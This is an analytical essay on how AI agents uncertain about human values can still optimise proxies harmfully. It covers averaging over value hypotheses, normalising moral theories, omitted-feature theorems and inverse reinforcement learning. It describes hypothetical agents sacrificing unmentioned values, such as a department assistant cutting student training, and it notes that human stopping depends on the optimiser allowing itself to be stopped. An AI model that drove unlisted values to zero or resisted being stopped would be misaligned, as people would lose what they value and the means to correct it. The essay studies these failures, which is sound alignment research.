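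*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* handles such cases by sorting variables into types. Some can be traded off against each other, some are necessary for anything else to have value, and some do exponentially growing harm if they fall too low. If too much competition and too little are equally likely to be disastrous, the expected harm at level v is (eᵛ + e⁻ᵛ)/2. This is 1 at zero and about 10 at 3 or −3, so the agent tries to keep competition near its present level.

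Armstrong finds that this scheme tolerates errors in the number of variables of each type, as the budget model does, but not errors in sorting variables into those types. An agent that treats something necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, as one good among many may give it up for more of the others, which would reduce the true utility to zero.

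## When mistaken value hypotheses outvote the correct one

In Armstrong's budget model, the agent's hypotheses disagree about which variables matter but agree about nearly everything else. Hypotheses about human values could differ much more, and Demski's main objection in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* is about that case. People worry about Goodhart's law because a utility function that is nearly right can still be dangerous to optimise. If an agent averages several such functions, it gets another that is nearly right, and it is unclear why optimising the average should be any safer.

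The average of the candidate value functions might be closer to the truth than any one of them, in which case the agent could optimise it harder before causing disaster. Demski sees this as only a difference of degree. Averaging might also encourage the agent to hedge, because a plan that is terrible under one hypothesis gets a lower average score. Demski considers this incentive weak, since moderate gains under many other hypotheses can make up for the loss.

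### Ten hypotheses and two plans

Suppose the university department's assistant has ten equally probable hypotheses about what the department values, and one of them is exactly right. A familiar plan scores 0.5 under all ten. An unfamiliar plan, which hands most of the research to software and stops training students, scores 3 under the nine mistaken hypotheses and −20 under the true one. Its average score is (9 × 3 − 20)/10 = 0.7, so the assistant chooses it over the familiar plan.

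Realizability holds here, and the true hypothesis is as probable as any other. But its 10% probability only determines its weight in the expected score, so the assistant will accept a loss of 9 points under the true hypothesis in return for slightly more than 1 point under each of the others. The 10% does not guarantee that a tenth of the budget, or a tenth of the achievable value, goes to what the department really cares about.

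Demski roughly estimates that the true hypothesis needs a probability above one half before the agent is sure to give it any consideration. Suppose each plan gets a score from 0 to 1 under each hypothesis, and some plan scores 1 under the true hypothesis, which has probability p. That plan has an expected score of at least p. A plan that scores 0 under the true hypothesis and 1 under all the others has an expected score of 1 − p, which is more than p if p is below one half. If p is above one half, the agent's choice must score at least 2 − 1/p under the true hypothesis, which is about 0.33 when p is 0.6 and 0.89 when p is 0.9.

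In the department's case, the scores have no such limits, and the true hypothesis would need a probability of only about 11% for the assistant to keep the familiar plan. But if a more thorough search found a plan that scored 30 under the mistaken hypotheses and −20 under the true one, the true hypothesis would need 59%.

A defender of averaging can fairly say that the assistant made a good bet given its beliefs. The example counts against averaging only if there is reason to distrust the probabilities or the scores.

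### Paperclips and staples

A commenter on Demski's post suggested that an agent uncertain between a mistaken value hypothesis and a better one might compromise between them. In the commenter's example, designers assign 50% probability to the mistaken idea that people value only endorphins and 50% to a broader idea of happiness. Outcomes that are good by the broader idea also involve endorphins, so the agent would choose them as long as they came close to the maximum for endorphins. The commenter admitted that this mistake is so bad that the agent would probably still fill half the universe with drugged rats, but thought the mixture could correct milder mistakes.

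Demski replied with the example of an agent that assigns 50% probability to maximising paperclips being the right goal and 50% to maximising staples. The agent might look for a hybrid object that counts as both. If it has enough material for 100 paperclips or 100 staples, making only one kind has an expected value of 50, and so does splitting the material. Hybrids do better only if the agent can make more than 50 of them. If each hybrid needs more than twice as much material as a paperclip, the agent has no reason to compromise, and if the probability for paperclips rises to 51%, it makes only paperclips.

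In both examples, the result depends on whether one outcome can score well under both hypotheses. Demski claims that uncertainty alone does not make such an outcome available, so anyone defending the Bayesian approach needs another assumption.

### Overlap and steep losses

Demski suggests assuming that it should be hard to satisfy most of the probable hypotheses while completely failing another. All of them are attempts to generalise from the same evidence about people, so they should have much in common.

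Even a small overlap between the mistaken hypotheses and true utility can change the assistant's choice. Suppose each of the nine mistaken hypotheses is a blend of 1% true utility and 99% something else, and the unfamiliar plan scores 3 on the mistaken part. The plan's average then falls from 0.7 to 0.49, and the assistant keeps the familiar plan. If the unfamiliar plan scores 30 on the mistaken part, the overlap would have to be more than 54% for the assistant to keep the familiar one. Overlap therefore protects less when the agent can find plans that score higher on the mistaken part, which is Demski's original worry about harder optimisation.

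Armstrong replied that an agent would sacrifice the true utility completely only if that utility were roughly proportional to resources. If it falls steeply when some key variable runs low, as the idea of fragile value implies, the losses will probably be limited. For example, if value under each hypothesis is the logarithm of the money spent on it, the agent divides its budget in proportion to the probabilities, so a hypothesis with 10% probability gets a tenth of the money. Demski agreed that some extra assumption is necessary but was reluctant to make one about resources. Demski preferred to rely on how the agent learns its hypotheses, but doubted that this would be quite enough.

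### Asking, and what remains afterwards

Another commenter argued that disagreement between hypotheses makes asking people worthwhile. In the department's case, learning which hypothesis is true would raise the assistant's expected value from 0.7 to 2.75, so it should be willing to give up quite a lot to find out. The commenter expected such an agent to stick mostly to plans that look good under every hypothesis and to ask people before trying anything off-distribution, meaning unlike the cases where it has had evidence about value.

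Demski accepted that the agent would investigate, but pointed out that investigation has diminishing returns. An agent should not spend a galaxy's resources on ever finer details of human preferences, or take people apart atom by atom to study them. It may also be unable to obtain evidence that distinguishes between the remaining hypotheses. At that point it optimises the average of those hypotheses.

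Demski also doubted that the best-scoring plans would be familiar ones. The hypotheses agree closely about plans that resemble the evidence, and some of those plans will score fairly well under all of them. But there are far more off-distribution plans, and their scores vary more between hypotheses, so the plans with the highest average scores are likely to be off-distribution.

The commenter asked why an intelligent agent would have ruled out every hypothesis that condemned such a plan. Demski answered that those hypotheses could be "out-voted" without being ruled out. The commenter also suggested that the agent should try to think of a new hypothesis under which an unusual plan would be disastrous. Demski's answer weakens this suggestion too, because the department's assistant already has such a hypothesis and still adopts the plan.

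The commenter also considered banning any plan with at least a 5% chance of falling below some minimum, but disliked having to choose both the percentage and the minimum arbitrarily. The ban could stop the unfamiliar plan in the example, where the chance of disaster is 10%. It would not stop the plan if there were thirty equally probable hypotheses and the plan fell below the minimum only under the true one, because the chance would then be about 3%.

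Disagreement between hypotheses does not always lead to a sacrifice. Suppose the assistant can choose among a million unfamiliar plans, and each plan's scores under the ten hypotheses are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best plan's average score will be about 1.5. Under the true hypothesis, that plan beats the familiar plan's 0.5 about 86% of the time and scores below zero only about 5% of the time. The danger is greater when a plan does well under nine hypotheses by using up something that matters under the tenth, as paperclips use up the metal for staples. Demski expects highly optimised plans to involve such trade-offs, but grants that a search might instead find plans that do better under every hypothesis.

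### Scores without a common unit

All these averages assume that a point is worth the same under every hypothesis, but Neth noted that preferences alone do not fix a common scale. The choice of scale can decide whether the true hypothesis is outvoted. For example, if the assistant multiplies every score under the true hypothesis by 1.2, the familiar plan averages 0.51 and the unfamiliar one 0.3, so the assistant keeps the familiar plan.

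Philosophers face this problem in asking how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give an example with two equally probable theories and three options. The table adds each option's average to their example, first using the original numbers and then dividing the second theory's numbers by ten so that both theories' numbers run from 0 to 10.

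| Option | First theory | Second theory | Average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 5 |

Rescaling changes the best option from C, which is the worst under the first theory, to B, which is nearly best under both.

Two theories can agree about a particular comparison without that agreement giving them a common unit. Suppose one theory adds up everyone's years of life, while another adds up the square roots of those years and so gives more weight to people who have had fewer. Under both, giving nine more years to each of two people of the same age is twice as good as giving them to one. If the people are 16, the benefit to each is 9 under the first theory and √25 − √16 = 1 under the second. If they are 64, it is 9 and about 0.54. Equating the benefits would therefore make one unit of the second theory worth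 9 units of the first at age 16 and about 16.5 at age 64.

Another idea, proposed by a commenter on Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, is to give a dollar the same value under every theory. The commenter thought this sensible for learning people's values but not for moral uncertainty. It can go wrong if money hardly matters under some theory, because everything else that matters under that theory then gets an enormous weight.

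### Giving every hypothesis equal influence

If there is no common unit, designers could choose scales that give equally probable hypotheses equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good under every theory, and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this favours theories that sort everything into two classes. They imagine someone who is 99% confident in a theory whose worst outcome is 10 billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. On Lockhart's scale, a lie is as bad as 10 billion lives of agony. This person could not lie to a murderer to save their family, even if they were only 0.000001% confident in the second theory.

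*Moral Uncertainty* recommends giving all theories the same variance instead, by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation across the options. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on the choice, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory's scores are from being equal. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* also argues for equalizing variance, and treats comparing utilities between people as formally the same problem.

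This protects the agent from hypotheses that have influence only because someone expressed their values in large numbers. But it also discards information about how much is at stake. When there are only two plans, their scores differ by the same amount under every hypothesis, so the assistant follows whichever plan is better under the more probable group of hypotheses. It would choose the unfamiliar plan even if that plan scored −20 million under the true hypothesis.

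The result can also depend on plans that the agent would never choose. Suppose the assistant could close the department, which scores −30 under the nine mistaken hypotheses and −20 under the true one. Adding this option raises the standard deviation of the scores under each mistaken hypothesis from 1.25 to 15, while under the true one it stays near 10. The assistant now keeps the familiar plan. Designers could remove this dependence by excluding any plan that another plan beats under every hypothesis, but then the assistant would return to the unfamiliar plan.

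Even describing the same options differently can change the variance. If the assistant lists one plan as two because it could print the report in blue or black ink, that plan's scores count twice. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that the agent should give each option a size and divide that size if it splits the option. Armstrong, who worked on the problem with MacAskill, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, still considers it a big worry that irrelevant details can affect the variance. Armstrong compared five methods and found that Lockhart's had the best formal properties, but was most drawn to a scale based on the gap between a random policy and the best one.

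Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods which avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse under every theory than the opposite choices. Suppose an agent has three equally probable hypotheses and faces three proposals. Each proposal gains 1 point under two hypotheses and loses 3 under the third, which is different for each proposal. If the agent equalises the variance separately for each decision, it accepts all three proposals and ends up 1 point worse off under every hypothesis. If it had a common scale and averaged the points across hypotheses, it would reject all three.

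### Multiplying instead of adding

Demski mentions another rule, which is to multiply the hypotheses' scores together after raising each one to the power of its probability. If any score is zero, so is the whole product, which means that the agent never gains by reducing one hypothesis to zero for the sake of the others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, study a version that comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Each hypothesis has a baseline d, which represents what would happen if negotiations failed, and the agent maximises

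(U₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (U₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (Uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ,

considering only plans that are no worse than the baseline under any hypothesis. This needs no common unit, because multiplying all the scores under one hypothesis by ten multiplies every plan's product by the same amount.

The paperclip and staple agent would now use half its material for each, unless it could make more than 50 hybrids. For the department's assistant, the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is zero under every hypothesis, it rules out the unfamiliar plan, and the assistant keeps the familiar one or, if it can choose lotteries, accepts a 0.2% chance of the unfamiliar plan. If the baseline is the worst available score under each hypothesis, both plans have a product of zero, and the assistant does best with a lottery that has a 90% chance of the unfamiliar plan. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no compelling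 way to choose the baseline, since the bargaining is only a metaphor.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe two more problems with the rule. It uses expected scores, so the paperclip and staple agent would be equally willing to toss a coin and use all its material on the winning product. The rule can also give different results depending on how the agent groups its decisions. In their example, the agent faces two decisions and considers two theories equally probable. A different decision is far more important under each theory. If the agent considers both decisions together, it follows each theory on the decision that matters most under that theory, and scores 9 under both. If it considers them separately, it tosses a coin each time and has an expected score of 0 under both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer averaging with normalised scales.

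A more literal way to guarantee each hypothesis a share is to divide up the resources. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version of bargaining in which representatives of each theory receive resources in proportion to the theory's probability. A hypothesis with 10% probability would then start with a tenth of the department's budget, which averaging does not guarantee. But the other representatives could still spend the remaining nine tenths on something very harmful under that hypothesis.

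### A parliament of hypotheses

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggests imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. They believe each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to negotiate with small groups.

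In the department's parliament of 100 delegates, ten represent the true hypothesis. If everyone votes for their preferred plan, the delegates expect a 90% chance of the unfamiliar plan and a 10% chance of the familiar one. That lottery is worth 2.75 under the mistaken hypotheses and about −18 under the true one. So all the delegates would prefer a third plan worth, for example, 2.8 under the mistaken hypotheses and −1 under the true one. Such a plan could be to use the software but continue training students. If no such plan exists and the ten delegates have nothing else to trade, the unfamiliar plan wins by 90 votes to 10.

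When the parliament deals with several issues at once, the ten delegates can give up their votes on minor matters to get their way on student training. How much this issue matters to them depends only on how it compares with other issues under their own hypothesis, so the parliament needs no common unit. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, argue that this also stops a very improbable theory from dominating every decision just because it assigns enormous importance to everything.

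Newberry and Ord concede that the parliament's choices can form a cycle. With three equally probable hypotheses, it may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by two thirds of the votes. If it considers decisions one at a time, it could also accept three proposals that together make the outcome worse according to every hypothesis. It could avoid this by settling every decision the agent will ever face in a single negotiation, but Newberry and Ord accept that the result would be intractable to compute.

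## Objectives that leave out something people value

In the department's parliament, delegates for the nine mistaken hypotheses outvoted those for the true one, but the true hypothesis still had ten delegates who could bargain for it. If no value hypothesis mentions a feature of the world, no delegate will bargain for that feature. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives the example of an AI whose target refers only to world GDP and human survival. No function of these two variables will make the AI care about human happiness, and averaging such functions only produces another function of the same two variables.

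*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a state of the world as a list of features. People want more of every feature, but raising any of them uses up a shared resource, and each has a lower bound. The proxy rises with every feature it includes and doesn't depend on the others. The paper proves that if the optimiser pushes the proxy as high as it can and settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state.

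The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the final state left some feature that the proxy omits above its lower bound. The optimiser could lower that feature slightly, which would free some of the resource without changing the proxy. It could then raise the proxy by using the freed resource on a feature that the proxy includes. The final state therefore did not maximise the proxy.

Neth gives an example with two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. The true utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone.

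| State | x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| x raised as far as possible with y unchanged | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Proxy maximised | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| True utility maximised | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

The optimiser can at first increase x without reducing y, because the starting state leaves some resources unused. Once those resources are used up, it can increase x only by reducing y. A small increase in x then reduces y by 1.5 times as much at first, and by 19 times as much by the end.

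### Why averaging doesn't help

If every value hypothesis rises with the features it includes and none includes y, the same is true of the averaged utility, so the theorem applies to it. Uncertainty can protect a feature that only some hypotheses include, as it did in Armstrong's budget model, but a variable missing from Armstrong's list of 1,005 would have received no money.

Suppose the department's assistant controls three features: the number of results, their depth and the training of students. Each starts at 3 and cannot fall below zero, and the cost rule is like Neth's, with a limit of 30. The assistant gives 50% probability to the hypothesis that only number matters and 50% to the hypothesis that only depth matters. The department actually values number plus training, so the starting state is worth 6. The assistant raises number and depth to 3.86 each and cuts training to zero, which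 reduces the true utility to 3.86. If it first asks which of its two hypotheses is better and is told "number", it raises number to 4.81 and again cuts training to zero, so the true utility is 4.81. This is better than 3.86, but still below the starting value of 6 and far below the achievable 7.72.

The assistant would also see no reason to ask about training, however much the answer would help. In Neth's example, learning that beauty matters would be worth about 2.4, the difference between 6.64 and 4.25.

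The theorem assumes that the omitted feature competes with the others for resources and that the proxy score can always be raised further. If the department wanted forty papers a year and no more, an assistant that could produce them without using the teaching budget would gain nothing by cutting that budget.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving the unmentioned features to their lower bounds may not be a bad result. If those features matter little, gains elsewhere could make up for the loss. To show when gains cannot do so, they add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the set of states that reach a given level of true utility and that resources allow, ignoring the lower bounds. Compactness holds if this set is closed and bounded for every level. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or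 takes true utility below the given level.

They prove that Compactness holds exactly when maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. In the example, if beauty can fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero, the optimiser gives up those ten units to raise x from 4.25 to only 4.32, and true utility drops to about −5.7.

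Neth argues that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low, and they might not be. If the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, Compactness holds, yet maximising x raises the true utility from 4 to 4.25, because y cannot fall below zero. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. For example, the utility function 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾) always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states exactly as x + y does. Maximising x then does the same kind of damage as it does when the true utility is x + y, but Compactness fails.

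Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximises the true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than today's.

Combined with the theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy will miss the best state, and Actual Balance implies that maximising it will eventually leave people worse off than at the start. Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, but it satisfies Actual Balance only from (3, 3), not from (2, 2). The true utility at (3, 3) is 6, and no state without beauty has a true utility above 4.25.

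Both conditions depend only on how the true utility ranks states, so, unlike averaging, they do not require different utilities to be put in common units. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming that maximising a proxy is harmful. Anyone who doubts the harm can doubt Actual Balance too, and the dispute is then about whether it holds for particular features. It is easy to believe that a department whose papers had no significance would be worse than the present one, however many it published. Actual Balance is less obvious for a feature that people value only slightly.

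Neth's main model contains no uncertainty, but an appendix sketches one way to add it, by treating each feature's level as an expected level. As Neth notes, this ignores correlations between features. A coin toss between (6, 0) and (0, 6) has the same expected levels as a certain (3, 3), but if value equals the lower of the two levels, the coin toss is worth 0 and the certain outcome is worth 3. The sketch also concerns uncertainty about what will happen, not about which utility function is the true one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertainty about preferences to future work.

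### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's values an agent would need to be safe. In their model, the probability of each outcome depends on the agent's policy and the environment. The true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. A designer sends the agent a message about the true reward, and the agent uses the message to build a proxy reward. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

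They define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below some safety threshold that lies between two baselines. The first baseline is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best expected result from a highly capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. This baseline may be much lower, because such an agent might rearrange the world to serve an arbitrary goal.

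Call the threshold T. Let B be the average true reward from maximising an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. Let α be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average probability, across environments, that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could bring it about. If the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and are also independent of which outcome distributions the agent can attain, then an agent that reaches the threshold needs a proxy containing at least

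(1/α) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

bits of information about the true reward.

The factor 1/α appears because the designer has to write the message without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose α is one in a million, meaning that one outcome in a million is attainable. The agent typically has to go about a million places down the proxy's ranking to reach an outcome it can bring about, so the ranking has to be good that far down. With T = 0.5 and B = 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. If α is one in a trillion, it needs at least about 290 gigabytes.

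Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. In their example of a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the expression in brackets measures how hard it is to find any safe outcome, not how long it takes to describe one. That expression reaches a terabyte at T = 0.5 only if B is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Their conclusion is more plausible if α accounts for most of the burden, because any particular sequence of future events is unlikely to be attainable.

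The bound also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is false of human values. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. This version uses the attainability of whole groups instead of single outcomes. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, and in the extreme case a group is no more attainable than any one of its members. That case is the most favourable to their argument. If instead a group has 1,000 members and each is independently attainable with probability 1/1,000, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the factor 1/α falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. The size of the bound therefore depends on whether the agent can usually find a way to produce a familiar kind of good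 outcome.

The theorem also covers a Bayesian agent that receives the designer's message, averages over every reward function compatible with it and maximises the result, even if its prior over rewards is exactly right. The proof begins by replacing the proxy with the posterior mean of the true reward given the proxy. This replacement never worsens the expected result and never adds information. The rest of the proof shows that even the posterior mean needs the stated number of bits.

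Limiting the agent's capability can help. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts from the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from an even mixture of them. They prove that, however few bits the designer can send, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline, as long as some of those policies are sometimes better than others. With a little pressure, the agent shifts slightly towards policies that the proxy favours, and even a very noisy proxy is right slightly more often than wrong. The theorem does not show how to find a suitable level of pressure, and the improvement could be tiny.

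### Reading values off the world

The proof also assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. This means the agent may use what it learns about the world to choose a policy, but not to revise its idea of what is good. Few Bayesians would accept this restriction. If an agent had correct probabilities and treated the world as evidence about values, it could always choose the best uninformed policy. It would therefore do at least as well as that policy on average, and so by definition could not cause a catastrophe.

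The simplest case that Marklund and colleagues analyse shows how much the assumption excludes. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe but half of all policies lead to safe ones. Their construction matches safe policies to attainable safe outcomes in order, so that the first leads to the first and the second to the second, and it does the same for unsafe policies and outcomes. Policy number 1,000 then leads to roughly the 50,000th attainable outcome if it is safe and to roughly the 505th if it is not. An agent that knew this rule could tell which policies were safe without any message from the designer. The real world has no such rule, but it does contain evidence about what people want.

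Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built an agent that infers what people value from the state of their environment. In one example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. The robot works out how probable the room's present state is under different reward functions that Alice might have, and infers that she dislikes broken vases. For example, if someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on half of all trips, it would survive ten trips with a probability of only about one in a thousand.

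The robot avoided the vase, and in other simulated rooms it learned to harvest apples and to keep a toy train supplied with batteries, although neither task was in its instructions. But when the vase stood far from Alice's route, the robot walked through it. Alice would not have broken that vase whether or not she cared about it, so finding it intact was not evidence that she cared. The robot did better when it was unsure where Alice had started, because some of the routes it considered went past the vase.

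Shah and colleagues mention a more serious gap. The robot would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because the oxygen is there in spite of what people do. The method also relies on a model of how Alice chooses her actions, and errors in that model would distort what the robot infers. Above all, the designers wrote the list of features by hand and included the number of broken vases. The robot worked out how much a listed feature matters, but it could not have discovered one that was missing.

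This evidence weakens the argument from the bit bound more than it weakens the theorem about omitted features. It is also doubtful that Marklund and colleagues' results apply, as they claim, to any objective from a modern industrial development pipeline. Developers commonly build reward models from networks that have already learned a great deal about the world from text, and such a proxy may well depend on the environment as well as on the true reward. The paper lists learning from the environment as a possible remedy that its theory does not cover.

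### A hypothesis for everything else

Designers could add a catch-all hypothesis that people value something no other hypothesis mentions. But the agent has to calculate an expected value from it. If the unknown feature is as likely to be good as bad, the two possibilities can cancel, as they did for competition among the department's staff, and the catch-all then has no effect.

The catch-all makes a difference only if it has some content. One option is to assume that unknown features are best left near their present levels, which would be reasonable if people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an optimiser holds every unmentioned feature constant and its proxy is right about the rest, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In Neth's example, such an optimiser would stop at 6.58, close to the best possible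 6.64. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that it will remain difficult for an optimiser to avoid changing features that nobody has listed. A general penalty on change also blocks improvements. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, agents with such a penalty did not put a new battery in the train unless the penalty was small and the instructions specified a working train.

A catch-all can also help the agent detect that its other hypotheses are failing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person pushing a robot arm to keep it farther from her body. The robot's hypotheses don't include distance from people, so an ordinary learner would settle on the closest available explanation, such as a preference about the arm's distance from the table, and change its behaviour in a way she never intended. The proposed robot first judges how well its hypotheses explain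 the push, and learns little from it if they explain it badly. In a user study with a real robot arm, this reduced unintended learning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method to demonstrations, and points out that ordinary uncertainty over objectives doesn't account for the possibility that every hypothesis is wrong.

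Suppose the push has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under every listed hypothesis and 1 in 10 under a catch-all with a prior of 1%. The catch-all's probability then rises to about 50%. The designers had to choose 1 in 10 without knowing the missing hypothesis, and 1 in 100 would have given about 9%. Even at 50%, the robot knows only that something is wrong. It can slow down or ask, but it has no new goal to put into its average. It also needs somebody to notice the harm and push.

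*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a robot detect which features its training has left unclear and ask people about them. It assumes that the robot already has a set of candidate features, so it addresses uncertainty about those features rather than features missing from the set.

### Revising the objective along the way

Armstrong's own reply to the problem is to let the AI add variables as its knowledge and power grow. That is the purpose of Armstrong's work on "model splintering", which studies what happens when the concepts in an agent's old model no longer fit new situations. In the department, "a publication" used to imply that some member of staff had thought about a problem. Once software writes the papers, a publication no longer implies this, so the assistant needs a separate variable for whether anyone has thought about the problem.

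Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so an agent cannot add a variable to its model by ordinary Bayesian updating. It needs another rule to decide how much the new variable might matter, and that rule can be wrong too. The agent may also add the variable too late. In Neth's example, an agent that adds beauty to its model only after reducing beauty to zero can still reach 6.64 if beauty can be rebuilt, but is stuck at 4.25 if it can't.

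People could instead change the proxy themselves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this guarantees nothing if the robot might destroy an unmentioned feature for a negligible gain, because the only safe option is then to switch it off immediately. They then assume an efficient robot, which gives up unmentioned features only to the extent that doing so helps the proxy. People choose the proxy according to each feature's sensitivity, which is the gain in true utility per unit of resource spent on that feature. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive features, any nearby state with a higher proxy also has a higher true utility. The sensitivities change as the robot changes the state, so people have to update the proxy before increasing it stops increasing true utility.

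If the robot can also hold every unmentioned feature constant, a proxy that always contains the most and the least sensitive features eventually leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, when people usually use a proxy because they can't do that. Requiring good results on a set of proxies has a similar weakness, because they may all omit the same feature.

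Neth prefers a less demanding strategy, in which people watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, stop the optimiser when they get worse, and look for a better proxy. In the two-feature example, if the optimiser raises x for as long as it can before changing y, people who stop it at the first decline will end up with nearly 6.58, without identifying beauty as the missing feature. But another optimiser might reduce y from the start, the harm might appear only after a delay, or people might blame it on something else. The strategy also assumes that the optimiser will let people stop it.

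## Inferring values from imperfect human behaviour

Even if the agent's hypotheses include the true utility, it still has to work out which hypothesis is right. Much of its evidence will be people's choices, and people make mistakes. Inferring someone's goals from their actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. The result depends on the observation model, which here relates what people value to what they do.

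The simplest observation model assumes that people always choose the best option, so a single mistake would make the agent assign zero probability to the true hypothesis. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes by making the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's value to the person and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

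Suppose the department's assistant watches the head of department choose, again and again, between funding some short papers and funding a long project. If she values number, the short papers are worth 1 more than the project, and if she values depth, they are worth 1 less. With β = 1, she picks the short papers with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, if she values number, and about 0.27 if she values depth. The assistant starts with the two hypotheses at 50:50. When she picks the short papers once, the probability that she values number rises to

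(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

Each further choice of short papers multiplies the odds by e, so five in a row give odds of about 148 to 1.

### Reading a mistake as a preference

Now suppose the head values depth but has a habit the assistant doesn't know about. She is busy 70% of the time, and then she approves whatever is on top of the pile, which is always the short papers because their authors finish their proposals first. Otherwise she chooses as the Boltzmann model predicts, so overall she picks the short papers 78% of the time. The table shows what two assistants conclude from 100 choices, 78 of them for short papers.

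| Observation model | Chance of short papers if she values number | If she values depth | Odds after 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the habit | 0.73 | 0.27 | About 2 × 10²⁴ to 1 for number |
| With the habit | 0.92 | 0.78 | About 10,000 to 1 for depth |

Both assistants initially assign the true hypothesis a probability of 50% and see the same evidence. The first becomes practically certain of the wrong answer, and watching for longer only makes it more certain.

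A person's false beliefs can mislead an agent in the same way. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An agent that assumes people know everything relevant would infer that this person wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. Forgetfulness can also mislead an agent, which might conclude that someone who keeps forgetting passwords likes resetting them.

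Steinhardt and Evans also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she leaves it until the last day. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After six days, an agent that assumed Alice was noisily rational was very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she did it, the agent attributed all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned almost to its starting value. A second agent allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate costs, and it never became confident that she didn't care.

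Some errors start earlier, when the agent decides what counts as a choice. If an attacker hits a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it is debatable whether hitting back reveals anything about the pilot's values. Software that labels the reflex as an action already treats it as evidence of those values, and the agent cannot check the label because it never observes the pilot's mental processes.

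### When no hypothesis is true

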